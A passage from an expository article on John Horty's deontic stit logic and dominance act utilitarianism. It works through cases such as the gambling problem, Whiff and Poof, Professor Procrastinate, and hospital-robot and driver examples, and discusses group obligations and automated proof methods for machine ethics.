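| Stay on the dock | $h_5$: 4 | $h_6$: −6 |

Going to Ann is the set $\{h_1, h_2\}$, and the nurse's act of looking in on Ben is $\{h_1, h_3, h_5\}$. The models must meet two conditions. First, agents cannot choose now between histories that separate only later. Second, simultaneous choices must be independent, meaning that every combination of them is possible, so no cell of the table may be empty. If Ben's doorway were too narrow for the robot and the nurse together, a modeller would have to describe their options as trying to enter the room instead of entering it.

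### Seeing to it that

Horty uses two operators for agency. The first is *cstit*, short for "Chellas stit" after Brian Chellas, who had introduced a similar operator. Let $Choice^m_\alpha(h)$ be the act that agent $\alpha$ performs at $m$ on history $h$. Then

$$m/h \models [\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \iff m/h' \models A \text{ for every } h' \in Choice^m_\alpha(h).$$

In words, the agent sees to it that $A$ if $A$ is true on every history that its act leaves open. On $h_3$ the robot sees to it that Ben doesn't fall, because helping him guarantees that he won't. Ben doesn't fall on $h_1$ either, but the robot doesn't see to it there, because the same act would have led to a fall if the nurse had stayed away.

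By this definition an agent also sees to it that two and two make four, whatever it does. The second operator, *dstit* or "deliberative stit", excludes such cases by adding a condition:

$$m/h \models [\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: A] \iff m/h \models [\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \text{ and } m/h' \not\models A \text{ for some } h' \in H_m.$$

Under *dstit*, an agent sees to it that $A$ only if $A$ could have failed. McNamara doubts that deliberate action requires this, and recalls John Locke's prisoner, who gladly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The prisoner seems to have decided to stay, but under *dstit* he did not see to it that he stayed, because he could not have left. The condition also makes agency incompatible with determinism by definition, and many philosophers reject that.

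Horty defines obligation with *cstit*, which has a simpler logic than *dstit*. If an agent sees to it that $A$ in the *cstit* sense, it also sees to everything that $A$ implies. This does not hold for *dstit*, because some of what $A$ implies may already be settled.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, distinguish four statements about a car: it will change lanes (perhaps by skidding), it sees to it that it changes lanes, it can change lanes, and it ought to change lanes. The first describes what happens on a history, and the second uses a stit ("sees to it that") operator. Horty defines ability as the possibility of seeing to something, so the third is true if at least one available act guarantees a lane change. Whether the fourth is true also depends on the values assigned to histories.

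### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Suppose every history $h$ has a value $V(h)$ and some histories through a moment $m$ are best. On a standard analysis, it ought to be that $A$ if $A$ is true on all the best histories. According to a view associated with Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, an agent ought to do whatever it ought to be that the agent does, so agents' obligations need no separate account. In stit terms, an agent ought to see to it that $A$ if it sees to it that $A$ on every best history.

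Peter Geach objected to the view that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be that the agent does it. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so if it ought to be that he dances with her, it ought to be that she dances with him. The view therefore seems to imply that Fred's obligation is automatically Ginger's too. Horty replied that the objection confuses three claims: that the two dance together, that Fred sees to it that they do, and that Ginger sees to it that they do. Only the first is symmetrical, so Fred can have an obligation to see to it that they dance even if Ginger does not.

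The stit operators also separate two meanings of "Albert ought to win the medal", an example from *Session 10* (2019), a set of teaching notes on Horty's theory from Ruhr University Bochum. The speaker may mean that Albert deserves the medal or that he had better train. In a model where Albert can control whether he performs at his best but not whether he wins, it ought to be that he wins, and it ought to be that he sees to it that he performs at his best. But it is false that it ought to be that he sees to it that he wins.

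Horty rejected the Meinong–Chisholm view because of what he called the gambling problem. An agent has $5 and can keep it or stake it on a coin toss that will leave the agent with either $10 or $0. If a history's value is the number of dollars the agent ends up with, the best histories are those in which the agent gambles and wins. The agent gambles in all of them, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. The Meinong–Chisholm view then implies that the agent ought to gamble, and it would imply this even if the chance of winning were one in a million.

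Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, pointed out that this gambling example does not suit a utilitarian. The bookmaker loses whatever the agent wins, so if small sums are worth the same to both, total welfare is equal on every history and there is no utilitarian reason to gamble. Bartha suggests replacing the bet with a decision about research that might produce cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

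The hospital case also serves as an example, because its values are already totals. Its best history is $h_1$, on which the robot goes to Ann and the nurse looks in on Ben. The Meinong–Chisholm view therefore implies that the robot ought to go to Ann, however unlikely the nurse is to come.

McNamara sees a possible defence in rejecting the principle, on which the argument relies, that anything necessary for what ought to be also ought to be. Someone could then agree that it ought to be that the gambler wins but deny that it ought to be that the gambler gambles. Philosophers have questioned the principle on other grounds too. However, it follows directly from defining "ought to be" as truth on all the best histories, so a defender who rejects it needs a different definition.

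### Ranking acts

Horty's solution is to rank acts instead of looking only at the best histories. Since acts are sets of histories, he first defines an ordering of such sets:

$$X \le Y \iff V(h) \le V(h') \text{ for all } h \in X \text{ and } h' \in Y.$$

$Y$ is at least as good as $X$ if even its worst history is at least as good as the best one in $X$. It is better, written $X < Y$, if in addition $Y \le X$ is false. Applied directly to acts, this ordering no longer favours the gamble, which can end at $0. But it is too cautious, as one can see by comparing two of the robot's acts:

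| | Nurse looks in | Nurse does not look in | Set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take medicine to Ann | 10 | 0 | {10, 0} |
| Stay on the dock | 4 | −6 | {4, −6} |

The worst result of going to Ann is 0 and the best result of staying on the dock is 4, so the ordering cannot compare the two sets. Yet going to Ann is better by 6 whatever the nurse does. Ruhr University Bochum's notes make the same point about a student who doesn't know whether a strict or lenient professor will set the exam. A lazy student with the lenient professor may do better than a hard-working one with the strict professor, but studying is better with either professor.

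Horty therefore compares acts separately in each state, using sure-thing reasoning. A state is a joint choice by all the other agents, $State^m_\alpha = Choice^m_{Agent \setminus \{\alpha\}}$. The nurse's two options make two states. If a porter with three options were also on the ward, there would be six. For acts $K$ and $K'$,

$$K \preceq K' \iff K \cap S \le K' \cap S \text{ for every } S \in State^m_\alpha,$$

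$$K \prec K' \iff K \preceq K' \text{ and not } K' \preceq K.$$

The first line defines weak dominance of $K'$ over $K$, and the second defines dominance. The set $K \cap S$ contains the histories in one cell of the table. These definitions match the ones used so far when each cell contains one history, but they are stricter when cells contain several, because every history in one cell must be at least as good as every history in the other.

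As before, the optimal acts are the undominated ones:

$$Optimal^m_\alpha = \{K \in Choice^m_\alpha : \text{there is no } K' \in Choice^m_\alpha \text{ with } K \prec K'\}.$$

Finally, let $|A|_m$ be the set of histories through $m$ on which $A$ is true. The dominance ought is

$$m/h \models \odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A] \iff K \subseteq |A|_m \text{ for every } K \in Optimal^m_\alpha.$$

An agent ought to see to it that $A$ if all its optimal acts guarantee $A$. This condition does not refer to the history $h$, so an agent's obligations at a moment don't depend on what the others turn out to do. Under Horty's rival definition, orthodox act utilitarianism (OAU), obligations do depend on that.

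In the gamble, the set of values for gambling is {10, 0} and the set for keeping the money is {5}. Neither act dominates the other, even when heads and tails are treated as separate states, because gambling is better if the bet wins (10 against 5) and keeping the money is better if it loses (5 against 0). Both acts are therefore optimal, and the agent is obligated neither to gamble nor to refrain. If a losing bet returned the $5 stake, gambling would yield 10 or 5 and dominate keeping the money, so the agent ought to gamble.

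Agents with infinitely many options may have no optimal act. In a game won by whoever names the largest whole number, every choice is worse than some other choice. Horty has a more general definition for such cases. An agent ought to see to it that $A$ if each act that fails to guarantee $A$ is dominated by some act $K'$ that guarantees $A$, and every act that weakly dominates $K'$ also guarantees $A$. By this definition, a player ought to name a number above 1,000. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) uses the same definition in a logic that adds knowledge to Horty's theory.

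### What follows from an obligation

With finitely many acts, at least one is always optimal, because dominance cannot run in a circle. Several logical principles follow from this.

**Ought implies can.** If an agent ought to see to it that $A$, some available act guarantees $A$, namely an optimal one.

**Obligations cannot conflict.** An agent cannot have both an obligation to see to it that $A$ and an obligation to see to it that not-$A$, since an optimal act would have to guarantee both. Nor can one agent have the first obligation while another has the second. Because simultaneous choices are independent, an optimal act of one agent shares at least one history with an optimal act of the other, and $A$ would have to be both true and false on that history. E. J. Lemmon and other philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas reject this principle. DAU treats an apparent dilemma as a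 permission, so the robot ought to go to one of its two patients and may choose either.

Obligations are **closed under consequence**, meaning that if an agent ought to see to it that $A$, and $B$ is true on every history through $m$ on which $A$ is true, then the agent ought to see to it that $B$. This has a well-known awkward result, Ross's paradox. If someone ought to post a letter, it follows that they ought to post it or burn it. Likewise, if the robot ought to leave its dock, it ought to leave the dock or set off the fire alarm. The definition makes this less alarming, because "ought to see to $B$" means only that every optimal act guarantees $B$, so some ways of bringing about $B$ may be impermissible. No optimal act involves staying on the dock and setting off the alarm. Still, a designer who translates a machine's obligations into English should state the strongest ones, since people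 tend to hear "post it or burn it" as offering a choice.

Agents can violate their obligations, so $\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A]$ does not imply that $A$ is true. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give this as a reason not to express obligations in the temporal logics that engineers normally use to verify vehicles. In those logics, whatever is necessary is true, so an obligation expressed as a necessity could never be broken and would be of little use.

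In the gamble, it ought to be that the agent gambles, but it is not true that the agent ought to gamble. The reverse is also possible. Suppose one act yields 10 or 0 and a second yields 10 or 5, depending on the state. The second dominates, so the agent ought to perform it. But in one of the best histories, the agent performs the first act and ends up with 10, so it is not true that it ought to be that the agent performs the second.

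### Conditional obligations

Horty defines what an agent ought to do given $B$ by ignoring the histories on which $B$ is false and finding the optimal acts among the acts that remain possible. So the robot ought to go to Ann given that the nurse looks in, and to help Ben given that the nurse doesn't.

McNamara reports that Horty showed sure-thing reasoning to be invalid for conditional obligations. An agent can be obliged to do something given $B$, and also given not-$B$, without being obliged to do it unconditionally. Waiting in the corridor, with totals of 5 and 1, provides a counterexample. Waiting is not optimal under either assumption, so in both cases the robot ought to go to a patient. But without either assumption no act dominates waiting, so waiting is optimal too, and the robot has no obligation to go to a patient. The theory starts from reasoning by cases but blocks this use of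 it because dominance compares two fixed acts across all states, whereas "go to a patient" covers a different act in each case.

### How much "can" does an obligation require?

The "can" in Horty's principle means that the agent has an act that guarantees the result. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) collects ten readings of "ought implies can" from the philosophical literature, including this one. A weaker reading requires only that the result be possible, so it would allow someone to be obligated to bring about a lunar eclipse if one were due.

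Horty's reading does not require that the agent could fail, so every agent has an obligation to see to it that two and two make four. Several of the stronger readings rule out such vacuous obligations. One requires that the agent be able to guarantee the result and that the result might not come about. An obligation to keep Ben from falling would meet both conditions, because the robot can guarantee this by helping him, and he might fall if it doesn't.

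The strongest reading, control, also requires that the agent be able to guarantee the opposite. The robot cannot guarantee Ben's fall, since the nurse may come. If obligations required control, the robot could not be obligated to protect Ben unless it could also guarantee his fall, which seems absurd. Adding only the condition that the result might not happen removes the vacuous obligations without this consequence.

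### Axioms without numbers

Logicians also want to derive such principles from a short list of axioms. Yuko Murakami provided one in 2004 that is sound and complete, according to Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*. Sound means that everything provable is true in all of Horty's models, and complete means that everything true in all of them is provable. Write $\Box A$ for "$A$ is settled", $\Diamond A$ for "$A$ is possible", $[\alpha]A$ for "$\alpha$ sees to it that $A$" and $\odot_\alpha A$ for "$\alpha$ ought to see to it that $A$". In a common formulation, the axioms for obligation are:

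| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\odot_\alpha(A \to B) \to (\odot_\alpha A \to \odot_\alpha B)$ | Obligations carry over to what they jointly imply |
| $\Box A \to \odot_\alpha A$ | Whatever is settled is (vacuously) obligatory |
| $\odot_\alpha A \to \Box \odot_\alpha A$ | Obligations are the same on all histories through a moment |
| $\odot_\alpha A \to \odot_\alpha [\alpha]A$ | If $A$ is obligatory, so is seeing to it that $A$ |
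| $\odot_\alpha A \to \Diamond[\alpha]A$ | Ought implies can |

Further axioms govern agency and possibility. The most distinctive is independence, on which if $\alpha$ can see to it that $A$ and $\beta$ can see to it that $B$, then both can do so at once. Together with the last axiom in the table, it rules out conflicts between different agents' obligations. If $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $A$ and $\beta$ ought to see to it that not-$A$, then each can do so separately. By independence, they could then do so together, making $A$ both true and false.

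The axioms contain no terms for values or dominance. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) showed how to translate between models with utilities and models without them. The models without utilities mark at least one of each agent's acts as ideal. An agent ought to see to whatever all of its ideal acts guarantee.

We can get from utilities to these models by marking the optimal acts as ideal. A simple way to go back is to set the value of a history to the number of agents who perform an ideal act on it. An agent who switches from a non-ideal act to an ideal one then raises the value by 1 whatever the others do, so the optimal acts are exactly the ideal ones.

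The result can be strange if one reads the numbers as welfare. Lyon and van Berkel describe two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a British road. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right, but the law requires them to keep left. Counting compliant cyclists gives a value of 2 if both keep left, 1 if only one does and 0 if both keep right, so the safe but illegal outcome gets a lower value than a crash. If the value function instead counted only collisions, neither side would dominate and neither cyclist would be obliged to keep left. The obligations derived from either value function satisfy the same axioms.

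### Proofs by machine

Konstantine Arkoudas and colleagues encoded Horty's logic in a proof system called Athena in 2005. Their program could check proofs, but they did not specify a proof search that was guaranteed to finish. Lyon and van Berkel supplied one, based on rules first set out in Lyon's thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021).

The algorithm takes a formula and tries to construct a situation in which the formula is false. It breaks the formula into parts and introduces labels for possible outcomes as needed. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the record of the attempts is a proof of the formula. If one attempt succeeds, the algorithm returns that situation as a counterexample. A check for repetition prevents the algorithm from running forever.

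The proof of "ought implies can" shows how this logic works. Suppose agent $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $p$ but has no act that guarantees $p$. The agent has at least one ideal act, and since that act does not guarantee $p$, it has an outcome $u$ in which $p$ is false. But $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $p$, so $p$ is true in every outcome of an ideal act, including $u$. This is a contradiction, so $\alpha$ must have an act that guarantees $p$.

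Lyon and van Berkel propose that a machine, given some facts and obligations, could find out whether it has a further obligation, whether a planned choice would comply with those it has, and whether it can still fulfil all of them together. It could also show its reasons, since each answer comes with a proof or a counterexample. However, even without obligations, deciding formulas about several agents is NEXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow at least exponentially with the length of the formula. Lyon and van Berkel suggest that such methods may not suit decisions a machine has to make quickly.

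### Is an act as good as itself?

McNamara raised two objections to Horty's definitions that bear on how well they would serve a machine. The first is that under them an act may not be at least as good as itself. Suppose an act can produce a value of either 1 or 0 within a single state. For the act to be at least as good as itself, each of its histories in that state would have to be at least as good as every other, but a history with value 0 is not at least as good as one with value 1.

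This is a flaw in what Horty's symbols seem to mean, but it doesn't affect obligations. An act fails to be optimal only if another act dominates it, and no act dominates itself under either reading. Stipulating that each act is as good as itself would therefore leave the optimal acts unchanged. The general definition for infinitely many options is also unaffected, because it separately requires that $K'$ itself guarantee $A$.

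A more serious problem has the same source. Suppose two lottery tickets depend on the same coin. Ticket A pays 10 on heads and 2 on tails, and ticket B pays 9 and 1, so A is better whichever way the coin lands. If a person places the coin, heads and tails are separate states and choosing A dominates. But if someone tosses the coin, the result is not an agent's choice, so both results fall in the same state. A's lowest payoff, 2, is then less than B's highest, 9, so neither choice dominates and the agent may take the worse ticket.

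Horty presented his account of states as a first approximation, recognising that it left out natural causes. The obvious repair is to treat the coin as another agent, which works when the toss happens at the same time as the choice and independently of it. It fails when the agent's own act sets off the toss, because there is then no toss to serve as a shared state if the agent does something else. The designer's choice of which chance events to count as states matters a good deal for a machine, whose sensors and motors fail at random.

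### The gust of wind

McNamara's second objection concerns agency. Suppose someone shoots a person, but a random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. Under either stit operator, the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit, because firing did not guarantee a hit. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder." Fred's dance raises the same difficulty, with Ginger's choice in place of the wind. If she could refuse, Fred cannot see to it that they dance, although he can surely bring it about by asking her.

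The gust doesn't change the shooter's obligation beforehand. Suppose a hit has a value of −100, while a miss and holding fire both have a value of 0. Holding fire dominates because it always results in 0, whereas firing can result in −100 or 0. The shooter therefore ought to hold fire and ought to see to it that no bullet of theirs hits the victim. But if a missed shot were worth 1, perhaps because it scared off a dangerous dog, neither act would dominate and the obligation would disappear. This is an example of the more general complaint that dominance yields too few obligations.

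Assigning blame after the fact is harder. The logic can express that the shooter could have guaranteed the victim's safety but did not. But the same is true of a bystander who could have pulled the victim out of the way, and most people would not blame the two equally. An investigator who wants to know whether a robot caused an injury therefore needs a weaker notion of agency, one that does not require the robot to have guaranteed the outcome.

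Chance also limits what an agent can be obliged to achieve. If there is any chance that the robot's motor will fail on the way to Ann, no act guarantees that she gets her medicine. Since ought implies can, the robot cannot be obliged to see to it that she gets it. It can at most be obliged to set off. A designer can leave motor failure out of the model, or state the obligation as delivering the medicine unless the motor fails. A designer can also add probabilities, as Jan Broersen did in a version of stit logic cited in Ruhr University Bochum's notes. A result could then count as an agent's doing if the agent's act made it likely enough, so the shooter could be held responsible even though a gust of wind might have changed the result.

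## What if the best act depends on other agents or on one's own later choices?

Under orthodox act utilitarianism (OAU), unlike DAU, whether an act is right depends on what the other agents in fact do. Most act utilitarians judge acts this way. In Horty's models, a history $h$ settles what the other agents are doing at the moment of choice, so it picks out one column of the table. If $S_h$ is that column, OAU compares acts by

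$$K \preceq_h K' \iff K \cap S_h \le K' \cap S_h.$$

The right acts on $h$ are those that no other act beats in this column, and the agent ought to see to whatever every right act guarantees.

OAU therefore requires the hospital robot to go to Ann if the nurse looks in on Ben, and to help Ben if she doesn't. DAU permits either act in both cases, and even permits waiting in the corridor. But OAU is sometimes more permissive. Suppose the robot can only help Ben or stay on the dock, and the nurse looks in. Both acts yield 4, so both are right under OAU. Staying is still wrong under DAU, because it would have been worse than helping Ben if the nurse had not come.

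### Two drivers on a narrow road

Horty contrasted the theories with a case that McNamara traces to Holly Goldman and Lloyd Humberstone. Two drivers are heading towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each can swerve or continue, and there is only one direction in which to swerve. They avoid a crash only if exactly one of them swerves:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver continues |
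|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0 | 1 |
| First driver continues | 1 | 0 |

Neither act dominates the other, so under DAU neither driver has an obligation to swerve or to continue. Under OAU, each driver's obligation depends on what the other does. If both swerve and crash, each ought to have continued. If both continue and crash, each ought to have swerved. Each verdict is correct for that driver alone, but if both drivers had followed these verdicts, they would still have crashed.

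Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, describe the orthodox "ought" as backward-looking. A driver recovering in hospital might say in this sense that he ought to have swerved. The dominance "ought" looks forward from the moment of choice. On Horty's account, the driver may regret his choice but does not deserve blame for it, since either choice could have led to a crash. McNamara suggests that this distinction may explain why people waver about what is right in such cases. An automated car could use OAU to choose only if it could predict the other driver's choice, though an investigator could use it afterwards. A traffic rule requiring one particular driver to give way would solve the problem in advance.

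### Whiff, Poof and the two buttons

If both drivers satisfy OAU, they don't crash. One might hope that this holds generally, so that a group does as well as it can whenever each member does what act utilitarianism requires. Allan Gibbard argued in 1965 that it does not. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, made the point with two agents called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other:

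| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If both agents push, each satisfies OAU, because the total would have fallen from 10 to 0 if either one had not pushed. If neither pushes, each also satisfies OAU, because pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. Both agents can therefore do what the theory requires and still end up 4 units short of the best result.

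Regan also defended act utilitarianism against the stronger charge that following it can rule out the best result. In the best possible pattern of behaviour, no single agent could have raised the total by acting differently, so everyone satisfies OAU. But everyone can also satisfy OAU without producing the best result, and Regan thought this happens in many ordinary cases, such as paying taxes, voting and saving resources in a shortage.

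J. L. Mackie thought that rational agents of goodwill who understood the situation would choose the acts that lead to the highest total. Regan agreed that Whiff and Poof should obviously push, but replied that Mackie never uses the act-utilitarian principle in his argument. If Poof does not push, that principle requires Whiff not to push either, even if it was reasonable to expect Poof to push.

Regan used a second case to argue against appealing to symmetry. The appeal is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so a theory must require the same act of both, and the best act for both to perform is pushing. In Regan's second case, the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Reasoning from symmetry leads both to push, for a total of 3, whereas OAU is satisfied only when exactly one pushes. This matters for machines that run identical programs, because nothing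 in the program determines which of them should push. If each pushed independently with probability 0.8, their expected total would be 3.2. To be sure of 4, they need some difference between them, such as different serial numbers.

Another proposal, which Regan attributes to Peter Singer and others, gives each participant a share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan imagines 100 agents, of whom at least 60 must take part to produce a joint benefit. Anyone who stays out produces 1 unit alone. Suppose the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 agents are already taking part. The proposal implies that the last agent, Jones, should join because his share would be 1.1 units, even though the benefit is secure without him and his 1 unit would be lost. Now suppose the benefit is worth 50 units and 59 others are taking part. Jones's share would be only about 0.83 units, so the proposal implies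 that he should stay out, even though joining would secure all 50. OAU avoids both mistakes because it counts only the difference that Jones's act makes.

### What the pair ought to do

Under DAU, neither Whiff nor Poof has an obligation to push. If the other agent pushes, pushing yields 10 and not pushing yields 0, but if the other doesn't, pushing yields 0 and not pushing yields 6. Neither act dominates, so DAU permits both, even when Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't and the total is 0, the worst outcome. Under OAU, both acts are wrong in that case because either agent could have done better by switching, which makes OAU the stricter test here of what the agents achieve together.

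The pair does have an obligation, however. In *Group Oughts*, a chapter of his book, Horty (2001) extended the notion of ought from individual agents to groups. An act of a group is a combination of its members' acts, and the states are the choices of everyone outside it. Whiff and Poof are the only agents, so there is only one state, and their four joint acts have totals of 10, 0, 0 and 6. Pushing both buttons is the only optimal joint act. The pair therefore ought to ensure that both buttons are pushed, although neither member is individually obligated to push.

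Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, applies the theory to a less artificial case from Felix Pinkert. Two factories, each with 100 workers, stand on opposite banks of a river. Pollution from either would destroy the livelihoods of 100 people in a fishing community, but a factory that produced cleanly while the other polluted would go out of business. The number of livelihoods saved is 300 if both produce cleanly, 200 if both pollute and 100 if only one does. Pinkert adds that each owner would pollute even if the other didn't. Under standard consequentialism, which takes this as given, each owner acts rightly by polluting. Under DAU, which leaves open what the other owner will do, each is permitted to pollute but not obliged to. Under both theories, the two together ought to produce cleanly.

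Each owner can act rightly even though they act wrongly together, without contradiction. Nair quotes Derek Parfit's point that some properties of a group differ from those of its members. People who are each weak may be strong together, and "right" may work in the same way. This doesn't give either owner a reason to change, however.

Nair argues that if a group can bring about one history that is better than all others, its members' obligations under DAU at least never jointly rule that history out. An agent might reach this history by doing its part but could not by any other act, so no other act dominates doing its part. OAU, by contrast, can rule out the best history. If Poof doesn't push, OAU forbids Whiff to push, which is Whiff's part in the best plan.

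The guarantee depends on there being a single best history. Suppose a ward robot can carry a tray covered or open, while a cleaning robot either keeps the corridor dry or wets it:

| | Floor dry | Floor wet |
|---|---|---|
| Covered tray | 10 | 5 |
| Open tray | 10 | 0 |

An open tray and a dry floor together give the highest total, and each robot satisfies OAU. But covering the tray dominates leaving it open, so the ward robot has violated DAU. Regan's result that everyone satisfies act utilitarianism in any best pattern therefore holds for OAU but not for DAU. McNamara reports that Horty also found some arguments by Regan and Frank Jackson about how act utilitarianism relates to rule utilitarianism to be sound for OAU but not for DAU. DAU seems to give the better verdict here, because the ward robot took a pointless risk and was lucky.

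Allard Tamminga and Hein Duijf later studied how a group's members can fulfil a group obligation by publicly adopting a plan. Whiff and Poof could adopt the plan that both push. If Poof pushes, Whiff's only optimal act is to push, and vice versa. The pair's obligation can thus become an obligation of each member, but only if each may rely on the other to follow the plan.

### Regan's cooperative theory

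Regan wanted a theory with a property he called adaptability. The agents who satisfy an adaptable theory, however many they are, always produce the best result they can together, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory that only specifies which acts to perform can be adaptable.

To see why, suppose that Poof doesn't push a button. An adaptable theory then cannot count pushing as right for Whiff, because the total would be 0, when Whiff alone could have secured 6 and the two together could have secured 10. If the theory always permits at least one act, it must therefore permit Whiff not to push. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, the theory must permit Poof not to push. So when neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, yet they get 6 instead of 10.

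His alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, also requires agents to follow a decision procedure. Each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both cooperators, both push. The online essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof won't cooperate and is not going to push, Whiff should not push either. If neither pushes, at least one of them has failed to follow the procedure, so the bad result is no longer compatible with full compliance.

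The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar idea, and Jonathan Harrison objected that it was either circular or contradictory. Whether Whiff is a cooperator seems to depend on whether he has correctly identified Poof as one, and vice versa. Regan argued at length that the idea is logically sound, but he conceded that his definition of adaptability ignores any effects of the decision procedure other than the acts it selects. For example, two robots that exchange messages to establish who is cooperating may lose seconds while a patient is falling. The theory is easiest to apply when one designer controls all the machines and can give them a common plan, and harder on a road where cars from several manufacturers meet human drivers.

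### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's own later choices can raise the same problem as other people's. Nair, in *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, discusses a well-known example that Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. (Goldman had described a case with the same structure in 1978.) Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, and that would be the worst result. Nothing would prevent him from writing, but he would not do it. Horty gave the four histories these values:

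| | Later writes the review | Later doesn't write it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Declines | 4 | 5 |

The columns here are Procrastinate's own later choices. Writing a review after declining has a value of 4 because it would waste his time.

Actualists evaluate an act by what would in fact happen if the agent performed it. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so they say Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists look instead at the best course of action open to the agent, which is to accept and then write, so they say he ought to accept. Actualism treats an agent's later conduct the way OAU treats other people's conduct, as a fact to take into account.

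Actualism implies that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, because doing both would result in a value of 10, but also that he ought not to accept. An actualist must therefore reject the principle, valid in DAU, that if an agent ought to bring about two things together, it ought to bring about each.

What else actualists must give up depends on how they compare acts, and Nair distinguishes three versions of actualism. On a view attributed to Bentham, an act is obligatory if it would lead to a better outcome than not performing it. Procrastinate then ought to accept and write, and also ought to decline, but he cannot do both. On G. E. Moore's view, an obligatory act must lead to a better outcome than every act incompatible with it. Accepting and writing passes this test, but declining does not, so the conflict disappears. But Procrastinate then has no obligation to decline,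 and the advice to decline was what made actualism attractive. On a third, more recent view, an act is permitted if no incompatible act would lead to a better outcome. Accepting fails because declining would be better, and declining fails because accepting and writing would be better, so he is permitted neither to accept nor to decline. Nair thinks the principle that actualists must reject is plausible, and he counts its loss against all three versions.

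### Obligations over whole strategies

DAU supports neither side when applied to the first choice alone. Accepting leads to 10 or 0 and declining leads to 5 or 4, so neither act dominates the other and DAU permits both. DAU also does not imply that Procrastinate ought to avoid accepting and then failing to write, because accepting is optimal and leaves open the possibility of not writing. Nair points out the same result in a similar case, about a man who would misbehave at his former girlfriend's wedding, and finds it strange.

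Horty therefore defined a second kind of obligation, for whole strategies. A strategy specifies an act for each choice the agent would reach by following it. A trained program that selects an act for every situation is a strategy in this sense. The agent compares strategies by dominance, as it did acts, and ought to see to whatever every optimal strategy guarantees. Procrastinate's strategies lead to outcomes worth 10, 0, 4 and 5. Only accepting and then writing is optimal, so he ought to accept, as possibilists say. If he later fails to write, he violates his obligation then, but he was still right to accept.

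The result depends on the field, Horty's term for the moments one includes. If the field covers both choices, Procrastinate ought to accept. If it covers only the first, the strategic obligation reduces to the ordinary one and he may do either. Pigozzi and van der Torre explain that it is then as if he were gambling on his own later choice. But an actualist sees no gamble, since the example stipulates that he will not write. Horty could add this as a condition. Given that Procrastinate doesn't write, accepting leads to 0 and declining to 5, so he ought to decline. According to Nair, this doesn't capture actualism either, because possibilists also accept the conditional claim and deny only that Procrastinate may take his own failure as given.

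### Which later choices does the agent control now?

Both answers have a drawback. If an agent's future misconduct always counts as a fixed fact, the agent can escape an obligation by being unreliable. If it never counts, the agent may have to make a promise that it will predictably break, harming other people.

Holly Smith (formerly Goldman), Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross have developed a view between these two. It starts from a case Nair describes that is easier to judge. Someone could make everyone slightly happier by pressing a button but has cruelly decided not to. The fact that they won't press it doesn't excuse them, because pressing it is under their control. On a simple definition, agents have present control over a later act if they would do it if they now intended to, and would not do it if they now intended not to.

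The example leaves open whether Procrastinate has this control. Perhaps he would write the review if he now firmly intended to, but he has not formed that intention. In that case he ought to accept. Or perhaps any intention he formed now would fade before the book arrived. In that case he cannot now ensure that he accepts and writes, so he is not obligated to do both, and he ought to decline. Nair proposes using this test to choose Horty's field, which should contain the choices under the agent's present control. But if Procrastinate lacks control, Horty's theory only permits him to decline and does not require it, because both later acts remain possible in the model.

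A designer can often test directly whether a machine controls its later choices. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital robot at noon to bring Ben a drug at four, and will bring it herself if the robot declines. According to its records, the robot usually drops such tasks when the afternoon is busy. An actualist would have it decline, while a possibilist would have it accept even though Ben would probably miss his dose. But if the robot can make a reservation at noon for the four o'clock delivery that later requests cannot override, its past record is no reason to decline, and it should accept and make the reservation. If another program controls its afternoon schedule and ignores reservations, the robot should treat that program's behaviour as it would treat another agent's.

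The robot could also estimate how likely it is to keep its word. With Horty's values, and assuming that Procrastinate would not write after declining, accepting has the higher expected value if the chance that he writes after accepting is above 0.5. The logician Sven Ove Hansson objects to using such probabilities. In a passage that Nair quotes, he considers someone deciding whether to keep some extra income or give it to charity. He argues that the probability that this person will give should not influence the decision, because using it would mean not treating both options as open. This objection is convincing for a choice that the agent is making now, but much weaker for a choice that the agent will make later and cannot settle in advance, such as whether the robot will still be free at four.

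## What should an agent do when it cannot tell which act is best?

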